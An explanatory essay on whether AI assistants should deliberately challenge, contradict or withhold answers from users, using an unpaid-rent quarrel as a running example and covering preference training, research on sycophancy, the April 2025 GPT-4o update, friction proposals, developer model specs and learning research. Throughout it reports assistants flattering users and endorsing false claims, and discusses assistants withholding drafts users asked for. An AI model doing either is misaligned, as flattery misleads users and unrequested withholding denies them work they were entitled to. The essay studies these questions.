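# Should AI assistants challenge their users on purpose? Productive friction and its alternatives

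## What it means for an assistant to supply friction

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are computer programs that answer requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to behave as an assistant. Researchers have found that these assistants tend to agree with their users, praising weak work, going along with mistaken claims and taking the user's side in quarrels. This is called sycophancy, and developers are trying to train it out.

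Some researchers want assistants to question users, disagree with them or hold back answers on purpose, because they think the extra effort benefits the user. The usual word for such measures is friction. An assistant that questions its user compares well with one that flatters them, but it is harder to say whether it compares well with one that simply gives a truthful answer.

An example helps distinguish the alternatives. Two people share a flat. The rent was due on the 1st, today is the 12th, and one of them has not paid his half. The other tells an assistant this, adds that the flatmate is "three weeks late" and obviously has no respect for anyone, and asks for help writing him an angry message.

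### How preference training works

A model that can only predict text will continue a user's complaint as readily as answer it. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually start by training it on examples of good replies written by people or earlier models. They then use reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes as a loop in which the model writes replies to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated replies more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

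Much of the reward has traditionally come from human preferences. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method. Raters see several replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a second model, called the reward model, to those choices so that it can score replies no rater has seen. Finally, they tune the assistant to write replies that score well.

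The reward model's scores have a definite meaning. In the common Bradley-Terry version, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of half a point gives about 62%.

Suppose that raters look at two drafts for the angry flatmate, one repeating "three weeks late" and one correcting it, and that 62% of them pick the draft that agrees. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how tuning responds to such a preference. In the idealised case, tuning multiplies the probability of each possible reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Say the untuned model agrees with this sort of false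 claim in 20% of its replies, and every agreeing reply scores half a point above every correcting one. The share of agreeing replies rises to about 40% with β at 2 and about 65% with β at 4. The raters' preference is 62% in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how hard the training pushes.

By the same arithmetic, tuning makes the model more truthful if correcting replies score higher, and if the untuned model almost never agrees with the false claim, there is little agreement to amplify. The theory leaves open how often real reward models favour agreement. To find out, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had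 a model write several replies to each prompt and kept only the one that scored best. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and reduced it on the others.

### Why raters reward agreement, and how strongly

Assistants learn to agree with users partly because raters often cannot tell when a reply is wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and compared persuasive replies that endorsed them with replies that corrected them. The reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who had no internet access, also tended to choose the explained correction, but did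 so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. In a separate analysis of 15,000 pairs of replies, matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters chose. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

More recent work suggests that the effect is even smaller and varies between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one in three public datasets. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers play the part of a user; 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' replies; and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators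 in five countries. Often the raters were right to prefer agreement, because the user's claim was valid. But for false claims about moral and interpersonal matters, such as quarrels over rent, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and slightly below zero in Community Alignment.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. That would fit the Chatbot Arena figure, since its voters judge replies to their own messages, though the three collections differ in too many other ways for this to count as a test. The conjecture would also make intuitive sense, because a stranger comparing two drafts of the rent message, unlike the user, has no stake in whether the flatmate is a disrespectful person.

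Replacing human raters with automated ones does not remove the problem, because somebody has to write the automated rater's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against graders that were told to prize values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and the model ended up agreeing inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the graders played those values down. They had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, so the result shows that sycophancy can arise this way but gives little evidence of how often it does. Instructions can also be written to discourage sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce it in which Claude writes two replies to an invented relationship problem and a separate copy of Claude grades them against the company's written account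 of how the model should behave.

### Factual and social sycophancy

"Three weeks late" and "no respect for anyone" are different sorts of claim, and an assistant can be sycophantic about either.

The lateness can be checked. The 1st to the 12th is eleven days, so a reply that accepts the user's figure of three weeks is an instance of factual sycophancy, which means agreeing with a false claim because the user made it. Shapira and colleagues define the term in roughly this way and exclude errors the model would have made without any hint of the user's opinion.

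The assistant cannot look up whether the flatmate respects others, and it has heard only one side of the story. Endorsing the accusation anyway would be social sycophancy, the unwarranted affirmation of a user's actions, views or self-image. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term, basing it on the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of face, the self-image that people hope to maintain in front of others. Under its definition, a reply is socially sycophantic when it protects the user's face to excess. It may do this by validating the user's feelings and perspective even where that does harm, hedging where the user needs clear advice, accepting a doubtful framing without question, or siding with whoever is telling the story. *ELEPHANT* tested the last of these by giving models the same conflict twice, once from each party's point of view, to see whether the replies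 would side with both.

A fully sycophantic reply to the flatmate request would commit both faults. The assistant would write, "You're right to be furious. Three weeks late is outrageous, and it shows he has no respect for you," and then provide a draft that repeats both charges. Sycophancy seems to be concentrated in cases like this. Anthropic found it in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations in which people wanted personal guidance.

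The best-known failure of this kind was an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. According to OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and, in the company's words, was "fueling anger". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model told them it had potential. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

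The episode is useful here because the warning signs did not show up in the test results. Before release, OpenAI had run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought the new version felt off, but the company released it anyway. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public statement on the matter, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

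Short-term feedback also undervalues friction. If people rate a reply as soon as they read it, they have already enjoyed any flattery in it, but a question that saves a friendship next month has so far only annoyed them.

### Friction and its three forms

In *Better Slow than Sorry*, İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) make much the same criticism of preference ratings, which seldom cover more than a single exchange and so reward short-term satisfaction. They instead want what they call positive friction, "intentional movements that slow down the course of an interaction" for a long-term benefit. These moves may be unnecessary to the task, and the user may find them intrusive or unwelcome, but they are meant to prompt slow, deliberate thinking instead of a snap response. İnan and colleagues mainly had in mind assistants that book hotels or do household chores, and they sort the moves into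 several classes, including pausing and asking questions.

Their definition includes the hoped-for benefit. To test whether friction works, it is cleaner to define it by what the assistant does and treat the benefit as a separate question. Friction is then anything an assistant deliberately does that makes an exchange slower or harder for the user than a plain honest answer would. It is productive if the later benefit to the user outweighs the time and annoyance. İnan and colleagues themselves warn that too much friction frustrates people and drives them away, so even those who favour the idea can't take the benefit for granted.

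Friction is measured against a baseline, which is a plain honest answer. For the flatmate request, that answer is an angry message, because the user asked for one: "The rent was due on the 1st. It's now the 12th and I still don't have your half. I'm angry about this, and I need the money by Friday." Below the draft, the assistant notes that it left out "three weeks" because the dates make it eleven days. It doesn't judge the flatmate's character or congratulate the user on standing up to him. If the assistant had to ask how much was owed before it could write the draft, that question would not be friction either, because an honest answer would need the same information.

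An assistant can supply friction by challenging the user, which means questioning their reasoning or offering a counterargument, without necessarily believing the opposite. For example, it might ask, "Has he told you why he's late? If his wages came in late this month, would you still want to send this?" The assistant doesn't know whether his wages came in late, but it is raising a possibility the user may not have considered. It can do this in the same reply as the finished draft.

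An assistant disagrees when it has reached its own view and tells the user that they are wrong. It might say, "I think this message is a mistake. You want the money by Friday and you have to keep living with him, and an angry text makes both harder. I'd send two neutral lines." Unlike a question, disagreement can be false. Perhaps this flatmate has ignored every polite reminder for a year, and only anger gets him to pay.

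Withholding means that the assistant gives a hint, asks a question or delays instead of providing an answer it could have given. When a user asks for a message, for example, the assistant might say, "Before I write anything, what do you want him to do when he reads it, and how would you write the first sentence?" It might also offer to write the message in the morning. A user who finds a challenge tiresome can skip it and copy the draft, but withholding leaves the user without a draft to copy.

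Disagreement is the hardest of the three to classify, because honesty sometimes requires it. Changing "three weeks" to eleven days contradicts the user, but it is part of the baseline honest answer because a truthful draft could not contain the wrong figure. "I think it's a mistake" would also be part of that baseline if the user had asked whether sending the message was a good idea. The same words are friction when the user asked only for a draft and the assistant volunteers them.

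### What removing sycophancy leaves open

Suppose a developer eliminates sycophancy completely, so the assistant never again tells anyone that three weeks have passed when it has been eleven days, or that a flatmate it knows nothing about is disrespectful. The assistant can still write a plain draft, challenge the user, disagree, or withhold the draft, and none of these flatters the user. Choosing between them requires knowing what each does for the user afterwards, which is a separate question from whether it is honest.

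The difference between avoiding sycophancy and challenging users is easy to miss. A briefing from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes sycophantic systems as reinforcing users' biases "rather than challenging assumptions", and recommends evaluating AI systems by how well they challenge assumptions and promote critical thinking. That recommendation follows if sycophancy means failing to challenge users, but not if it means agreeing with them without good reason. Correcting a misleading statistic, the briefing's own example, requires only an honest answer.

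Some measures of sycophancy blur the same line. Anthropic's automated classifier checked for frankness and praise in proportion to merit, but also for a willingness to push back. Cheng and colleagues count adopting the user's framing without question as one of the faults. On a strict reading, an assistant that writes the plain draft commits this fault, since it never asks whether the flatmate might have a reason. The strict reading has some merit, because a friend who privately thought the message was a terrible idea and typed it out without saying so would not seem entirely honest. But it would also call for a challenge to every request that rests on a one-sided story, and most stories people tell about their flatmates are one-sided. Cheng and colleagues do not go that far. They say that the right amount of affirmation depends heavily on context, and they leave open what the ideal behaviour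 is.

The developers' own guidance is mixed as well. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted future models to behave like "a firm sounding board", which could equally mean giving frank answers or asking searching questions. In a later version of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives an example reply to a user who is thinking of cutting off all their friends. The assistant first disagrees mildly, warning that this might leave the user lonelier, and then mildly challenges the user by asking whether they have considered telling their friends how they feel. In the same passage, OpenAI instructs the assistant to help people find their own way and not to make their decisions for them.

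## Three answers and the case for each

A developer that has trained flattery out of its assistant still has three options. It can build in friction by default, give only plain honest answers, or offer friction on request and give plain answers otherwise. Under friction by default, the assistant asks the person with the unpaid rent what the flatmate's reasons might be. Under plain answers, it writes the angry message with the right dates in it. Under friction on request, it also writes the message, unless the user has told it to argue back.

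### Friction by default

One case for friction by default is that people learn from friction with each other. *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in *Science* by Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that sycophantic AI distorts social judgments and behaviour. It accompanied an experiment in which agreeable chatbots made people less willing to apologise. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Perry said that advice from real people can lead to friction, which feels bad but gives us feedback that is important to how we fit into our social world. The more distorted feedback we get instead, she argued, the less we know how to deal with people.

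So far this is an argument against flattery. It supports friction by default only with the further premise that the assistant has taken over a role friends used to play. Someone this angry about the rent might once have shown the message to a friend, who would have asked whether the flatmate had lost his job. An assistant that writes an accurate draft in ten seconds hasn't flattered the user, but the user never has that conversation. Myra Cheng, who led the research on social sycophancy, came close to this premise when she told Stanford University (2026) that AI makes it "really easy to avoid friction with other people", and that such friction can be productive. If she is right, an assistant needs more than honesty to replace the conversations it displaces. But one could equally conclude that the assistant should tell the user to talk to the flatmate. Perry's argument fits that remedy at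 least as well, since the feedback she values comes from the people one has to live among.

A different argument comes from office work. In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024), Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, begins with a history professor who asked the Bing chatbot how to evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson. The chatbot replied that, by general consensus, Jefferson was a complex and contradictory figure who championed democracy and tolerance but owned hundreds of slaves. Sarkar objects that a reader ought to ask who constructed this account, from what sources, and how other accounts differ. Historians train to ask such questions, but most readers don't, and the chatbot did nothing to prompt them. His objection isn't that the reply is false, and the reply doesn't flatter the professor.

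Sarkar is therefore criticizing the plain honest answer itself. He argues that when AI produces the text or code, the person's job shifts to judging the material and fitting it together, which he calls critical integration. This takes critical thinking, and many of the judgments have no correct answer, so a more accurate AI doesn't remove the need for that thinking. He also argues that software can improve critical thinking, sometimes by very simple means, and cites a reading program that interrupted students with questions such as what image they had formed from the text. Its users showed lasting gains in comprehension. He concludes that AI should act as a "provocateur" that points out thin arguments, asks about assumptions and sometimes questions whether the work is worth doing at all.

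The step about software is the weakest, because most of the evidence comes from education. Sarkar himself warns that the results may not carry over to professionals, whose needs and motives are very different from students'. *It makes you think* (2025) tried the idea on an office task. Its 24 participants drew up shortlists with an AI's help, and the system offered critiques of the AI's suggestions and alternatives to them. The study found qualitative signs of critical thinking but left measuring the size of the effect to later work. How people took the critiques depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much they knew about it, whether they could act on the critique, and how responsible they were for the outcome. With so many conditions, it would be hard to find one default that suits everybody.

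Sarkar also has a deeper argument, about where people's aims come from. In *Intention Is All You Need*, Sarkar (2024) argues that AI supplies part of a user's intention as well as carrying it out. He cites a study of 758 consultants in which most of those using ChatGPT kept around 90% of what it gave them, and the group's ideas varied less than those of consultants without it. In another study, of 293 people writing short stories, seeing even one AI-generated idea made the stories more alike. Sarkar thinks intentions often form when people meet resistance. A sculptor finds out what to make partly from what the clay will hold, and a carpenter has to work with the grain. He calls such resistances productive because they help a person work out an aim instead of blocking one they already had. By the same reasoning, someone who has to write the first line to the flatmate might discover that they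 mostly want the money.

This leads Sarkar to criticise his own earlier approach. Adding questions and critiques to an AI's output gives people more to read, when they generally want less from their software. He would prefer resistance to be a property of the tool, as pliability is of clay, though he admits that nobody yet knows how to build it. His sketches, which he labels speculative, include a program that does not outline a web design until the user has formed a rough idea of it, and another that leaves the colours and typography to the user. Both withhold part of the answer, whereas his earlier approach placed questions beside it. If the benefit fails to appear, withholding burdens the user much more than a question they could have skipped.

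The most radical proposal comes from Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024). In *Antagonistic AI*, they propose systems that oppose the user, including by being dismissive, rude or interrupting. They argue that assistants turn out servile because developers train them on how people feel about a reply in the moment, and companies profit from keeping people comfortable. Cai and colleagues think this servility infantilises users rather than respecting them, making them "helpless masters". A servile assistant soothes every worry and supplies every answer, as though its user couldn't cope with difficulty, while passing on its maker's ideas of good behaviour. They think an assistant that resists reminds users that it is separate from them and lets them exercise their courage and self-reliance.

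Cai and colleagues support this mostly by analogy with exposure therapy, devil's advocates in companies, and video games whose computer-controlled opponents make players better. They hope antagonism can bring benefits such as resilience, catharsis, self-reflection and better ideas. They distinguish three kinds. Adversarial antagonism tries to beat the user at something, argumentative antagonism opposes the user's ideas, and personal antagonism attacks the user's behaviour, appearance or character. Argumentative antagonism is a harsh form of challenge, but personal antagonism goes well beyond what most advocates of friction have in mind. It would mean, for example, telling the tenant that they are petty and bad at counting days.

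The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether antagonism works. They tried some systems on themselves, including "Debbie Downer", which harshly criticises any idea it receives, and one of them found it useful enough for brainstorming to keep using it. One also got the reply "quitting smoking is a stupid idea" from Meta's Llama-2 model. They then held a two-hour workshop where 17 people invented antagonistic products, such as an assistant that steps in when its user is about to overspend on food delivery. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to attack a draft of their paper as harshly as it could, one of its main criticisms was the lack of empirical evidence. They felt defensive at first and then revised the draft, which is a small example of the benefit they describe, though they had asked for the criticism.

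*Antagonistic AI* makes responsible use depend on consent, context and framing. Users must opt in after a thorough briefing and have an emergency stop within reach. Designers should let users report whether they are in a fit state, because an exchange that helps somebody one day may harm them the next. The system also needs a frame, such as an explained purpose or a role-play, that gives users some distance from the hostility. Designers should try the system on themselves first, consider a debriefing afterwards, and pass on warnings from earlier users. They should also keep the antagonism within what the user agreed to, so that someone who signed up to have their ideas attacked isn't attacked for their identity. The paper therefore gives reasons why friction might be good for people but leaves them to switch it on, rather than arguing for friction by default.

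İnan and colleagues defend a much milder position. The usual ways of scoring conversational systems penalise every extra turn, which encourages a system to guess what the user means and continue. A wrong guess can then go unnoticed until the system has booked the wrong restaurant. Slowing down at the right moment would reveal the assumption while it is still easy to correct. They sort the ways of slowing down into five classes. The table pairs their examples, from conversations about travel bookings and household tasks, with what each class might look like in the quarrel over the rent.

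| Class | What the assistant does | Example from İnan and colleagues | In the rent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption reveal | States a belief it had been relying on | "I assume you mean the center of town." | "I'm assuming he hasn't told you why he's late." |
| Reflective pause | Signals that it is stopping to think or check | "Let me think" | "Let me check those dates before I write this." |
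| Reinforcement | Repeats something it has already put to the user | Asking again whether to book for three people and two nights | "Again, it's eleven days, so I've left out 'three weeks'." |
| Overspecification | Adds detail nobody asked for | "i cleaned the mug", to someone who can see the mug | "The draft gives both dates and sets a deadline of Friday." |
| Probing | Asks a question | "Which drawer should I open?" | "What do you want him to do when he reads it?" |

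Much of this would appear in a plain honest answer anyway. A robot that doesn't know which drawer to open, for example, has to ask. The classes are also hard to tell apart in practice. When İnan and colleagues taught engineering students the scheme and had them label conversations, the best agreement between any two students on the five classes was about 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the students had to write their own friction, they mostly wrote questions. İnan and colleagues also found that friction made the task more likely to succeed in simulated interactions. That is encouraging for tasks such as booking hotels, but simulated users are a poor guide to whether real ones would lose patience.

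### Plain honest answers

The case for plain answers starts from a different view of the harm flattery does. Cody Turner, an ethicist at Bentley University, told Scientific American that at the most fundamental level sycophancy deprives people of the truth. He added that the damage may be worse coming from a computer, because users subconsciously take it to be more objective than a person. If the harm is a loss of truth, the obvious remedy is to tell the truth. Honesty includes mentioning, unasked, a consideration the other person would plainly want to know about, so a truthful assistant will often raise counterarguments without any policy of being difficult.

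Defenders of plain answers can then argue that friction has the same defect as flattery. A sycophant's praise is worthless because the sycophant would have praised anything, and an assistant that objects on principle would likewise have objected to anything.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose that 30% of the plans people bring to an assistant are bad, and that an honest assistant objects to 80% of the bad plans and, by mistake, to 10% of the good ones. When it objects, the plan is bad about 77% of the time (0.24 out of 0.31). The developer then adds friction by making the assistant object half the time when it has no objection of its own. It now objects to 90% of the bad plans and 55% of the good ones, so a plan it objects to is bad only about 41% of the time. The chance that a plan it lets through is bad stays at about 9%. In the extreme case, an assistant that objects to everything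 gives the user no information about whether a plan is good, just like one that praises everything.

However, the argument depends on the assumptions that an objection tells the user only that the assistant disagrees, and that the user can't tell a real objection from a staged one. An assistant could label its challenges, for example by writing "I have no particular reason to doubt you, but here is what he might say." A question like "Has he told you why he's late?" is also useful to a user who hasn't thought about it, whatever the assistant's motive for asking. The arithmetic is a strong reason to avoid unlabelled disagreement that the assistant doesn't mean, but a much weaker reason to avoid questions.

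There are two further reasons to prefer plain answers. The first is that most requests are for routine tasks. A person who needs an email written or a spreadsheet fixed may not want to get better at either, and they are entitled to spend the time they save as they like. The second is that the assistant knows very little about the user's situation. It has heard only one side of the story, which is as good a reason not to argue against that side as not to endorse it. It might ask the tenant to consider whether the flatmate's wages came in late when the tenant has already asked him three times and got no reply. An assistant that challenges by default will make many needless challenges like this, where the user was right or had nothing to gain.

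Sarkar's Jefferson example remains a problem for this position, because the reply was balanced and probably still didn't change most readers' views. A defender could answer that a good plain answer would have said where historians disagree. But that defence depends heavily on which counterarguments are relevant. If the flatmate's missing side of the story is always relevant, the plain answer to any one-sided story includes a challenge, and the two positions are nearly the same. They still differ when the assistant has no specific sign that the user is wrong. Advocates of friction by default would have it probe anyway, while defenders of plain answers would have it just write the draft.

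### What the developers' rules support

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave, and each contains support for more than one position.

OpenAI issued its current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. The new version has five core values, two of which bear on friction. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require the model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts. To support human agency, it should leave people better able to understand things, make choices and act on their own. A plain answer is enough to satisfy the honesty value, but the agency value could require more,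 because an assistant can respect someone's ability to choose without strengthening it.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length an OpenAI passage that covers almost exactly the rent case. OpenAI observes that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email, and says the model should consider how the user would respond to overlooked consequences or to a chance to think more deliberately. "When appropriate", the model can raise these considerations and help the user reflect. But OpenAI also warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines their agency and risks paternalism. If the model expects the user to change their mind later, it must not act as though they already had. A model that refuses to write the message until morning, because it expects the user to be glad of the delay by then, seems to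 make this mistake. So the passage supports challenging the user with a question alongside the draft, but counts against withholding the draft.

The competing views disagree mostly about what "when appropriate" means, which determines how often an assistant should ask the question. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case too, since many people have sent one and regretted it.

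Earlier versions take a similar position. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that the assistant may politely push back when a request runs counter to the user's best interests, which goes beyond correcting errors. But the company also ranked its rules by how easily a user could override them. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists that year's bans on lying and sycophancy as user-level rules, which hold until the user explicitly overrides them. The rules closest to friction, on pointing out when a request may conflict with the user's wider goals and on stating assumptions, are only guidelines, which context can override implicitly. OpenAI evidently thought that honesty should be harder to override than pushback. It has since continued to work on honesty. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported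 premises, such as "three weeks late".

In its general account of its rules, OpenAI also favours leaving matters to users. It writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. Models should follow the applicable instructions from the company, developers and users, because OpenAI values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". A model would be pursuing people's benefit on its own initiative if it slowed them down because it judged that this would do them good, rather than because its written rules or its user told it to.

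*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave, tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and to give honest opinions even when they are unwelcome, tactfully but without letting tact become dishonesty. Advocates of friction can point to its passages on autonomy, which ask Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to its remark that supporting a person's growth is a form of real care. They can also cite its instruction to engage critically with speculative ideas rather than offer empty validation.

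Other parts of Anthropic's guidance favour plain answers. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for a piece of code without wanting to learn how to write it. It considers paternalism and moralising disrespectful, and unrequested lectures unhelpful. Claude may voice concerns about how a user wants something done but should respect the user's decision. The guidance also allows for friction on request. It makes an exception to its position on reliance for people who have said they want to improve their own abilities, and users may ask for blunt feedback without diplomatic softening.

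Anthropic's honesty rules for Claude cover only sincere assertions. Claude therefore isn't lying when a user asks for counterarguments and it writes some it doesn't believe, because both of them know that the arguments may not reflect its views. A user who hasn't asked doesn't know this, so an assistant that plays devil's advocate by default has to say that it is doing so or phrase its challenge as a question.

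### Friction on request

The large developers already offer friction on request, mainly to students. OpenAI launched study mode in ChatGPT in July 2025. A student turns it on from a menu and can turn it off in the middle of a conversation. The assistant tries to find out the student's goal and how much they know, leads them through the material in steps with questions and hints, and checks their understanding with short quizzes. OpenAI wrote instructions for the existing model, with help from teachers and learning specialists, instead of training a separate one. It accepted some inconsistent behaviour so that it could change the instructions quickly.

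Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April 2025 and opened it to other users that August. In this mode, Claude answers a problem with something like "How would you approach this?" With the learning option in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, Claude writes most of the program but stops to leave marked gaps for the user to fill in. This is close to Sarkar's idea of a tool that leaves part of the work undone on purpose, except that the programmer has chosen this option. Google's Guided Learning, which arrived in Gemini in August 2025, breaks problems into steps, asks open-ended questions, and adds diagrams, videos and quizzes.

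All three modes rely on withholding, sometimes with some challenge as well. Trials can test how well this kind of tutoring works, but the argument for making it optional doesn't depend on the results. The same person wants different things at different times. A student who wants to understand integration on Tuesday may need only the value of an integral on Wednesday, for a physics problem. The two requests could be worded identically, leaving the assistant to guess what the student wants, so it seems sensible to let the student say.

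Choosing friction also changes how the user takes it. The tenant who has asked an assistant to argue back will read "Have you asked him why?" as the service they wanted, while another user might take it as a reproach. Consent also removes most of the worry about paternalism, since nobody is interfering with the user. And it lets users bind themselves in a mild way. On Sunday afternoon, a student can decide to do the week's problems without getting the answers from the assistant, knowing that at midnight on Thursday they would decide otherwise.

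But students can also turn study mode off, and they will want to when the work gets hard. At launch, OpenAI gave schools and parents no way to lock it on. A lock would help, but the choice would no longer be the student's.

A more serious difficulty is that people may not choose what is good for them. In experiments with 3,075 participants, researchers at Stanford University found that most people, given a choice of AI response styles, preferred the sycophantic one, and not for the quality of its advice. Defenders of choice can reply that a developer needn't offer flattery as an option, and that people might choose differently between plain answers and friction. Still, the users who most need someone to question their account of a quarrel probably won't look for the setting. Study modes don't help them either, and someone who wants an assistant to contest their side of a story generally has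 to think of asking for it in their own words.

Friction on request also needs a default. Most people never change a setting, so the developer in effect chooses for them. This position usually amounts to plain answers for everyone plus a switch, and it differs from the case for plain answers only in how much effort the developer puts into making the switch good and easy to find. An assistant could also ask once, early on, "Do you want help writing this, or help thinking about whether to send it?" Asking that question is itself a small amount of friction by default, and possibly the least burdensome kind.

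### Where the views part

Nobody in this debate defends flattery, and all sides would correct "three weeks" to eleven days. Their remaining disagreements are mostly about facts.

Study modes and Sarkar's tools that leave work undone are based on the assumption that withholding help teaches people. Taking the AI away and seeing what people can do without it would test this. If those who had to struggle do no better than those who didn't, withholding help only delayed them. If they do better only when they already wanted to learn, that would favour friction on request over friction by default.

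It is also unclear whether a challenge from an AI has the same effect as conflict between people. Perry's friend might be offended, might remember the conversation next month, and might be right about the flatmate because she has met him. An assistant can reproduce what the friend would say but has no friendship to put at risk. That may be enough if people learn from the content of an objection, but it may not be if they learn from having to deal with someone whose good opinion they want. In that case, the better advice would be to talk to the flatmate in person.

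Users may also not tolerate friction. Sarkar warns that constant criticism would frustrate people, and İnan and colleagues share this concern. Friction can't help users who leave for a more flattering competitor, however well it works on those who stay.

Evidence alone can't settle who may decide whether an assistant challenges its users. Even if asking a question before drafting every angry message saved a thousand friendships a day, it would still be open whether the developer, the user, a school or the model itself had the right to impose that question on someone who only wanted a draft.

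Finally, even a developer with good evidence and a clear right to act would have to train a model to challenge users well. The model would need to recognise when a challenge would help a user and otherwise answer plainly, although it has heard only one side of the story and its training has traditionally rewarded whatever raters liked at first sight. If it can't tell when a challenge would help, plain answers could be the better default even if friction is often useful.

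## When difficulty helps people learn, and when it only gets in the way

The claim that withholding help teaches people rests mostly on psychological research that didn't involve AI. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites this research in arguing that chatbots' quick, fluent answers take away a struggle that learning needs. The research shows that some kinds of difficulty improve learning, often by a useful amount. Other kinds have no effect or do harm, and psychologists know a fair amount about what makes the difference.

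### Performance and learning

In a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan, people learned three movement patterns, each of which involved knocking down three of six hinged barriers in a set order as fast as possible. Everyone practised each pattern 18 times. One group practised one pattern at a time (blocking), and the other practised the patterns in random order (interleaving). The blocked group improved faster, so blocking looked like the better method during practice. Ten days later the researchers tested everyone again. The interleaved group did far better when the patterns came in random order, and the blocked group seemed to have learned almost nothing. The two groups did about equally well when tested on one pattern at a time.

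Elizabeth and Robert Bjork, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, have a theory that explains results like this. In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (2011), they distinguish performance, which a teacher can observe during practice, from learning, the more or less lasting change that practice is meant to produce. Conditions that improve performance quickly often do little for learning. Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that hold performance back but improve learning.

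In this theory, each memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how well a person has learned something and how firmly it connects to other things they know. Retrieval strength is how easily they can bring it to mind right now, and performance depends only on this. Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, give the example of the address of a shop that someone visited for the first time this morning. They can recall it easily today, but it has hardly any storage strength. The name of their best friend at primary school probably has a lot of storage strength, even if they can't think of it at the moment.

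According to the theory, storage strength never declines, and the higher it is, the more a review raises retrieval strength. But the higher retrieval strength already is, the less a review adds to storage strength. The Bjorks give no formula for this in these papers, but a made-up one illustrates the effect. Suppose retrieval strength, R, runs from 0 to 1 and each review adds 1 − R to storage strength. A student who reviews an equation a minute after learning it, when R is 0.95, gains 0.05. If they wait a week and R falls to 0.4, they gain 0.6, twelve times as much. Some forgetting therefore makes the next review more useful, provided the student can still recall the equation or gets to see it again.

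### Four ways to make practice harder

Researchers usually report the gains from such methods as an effect size, d. This is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If d is 0.5 and the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the better group outscores about 69% of the other group.

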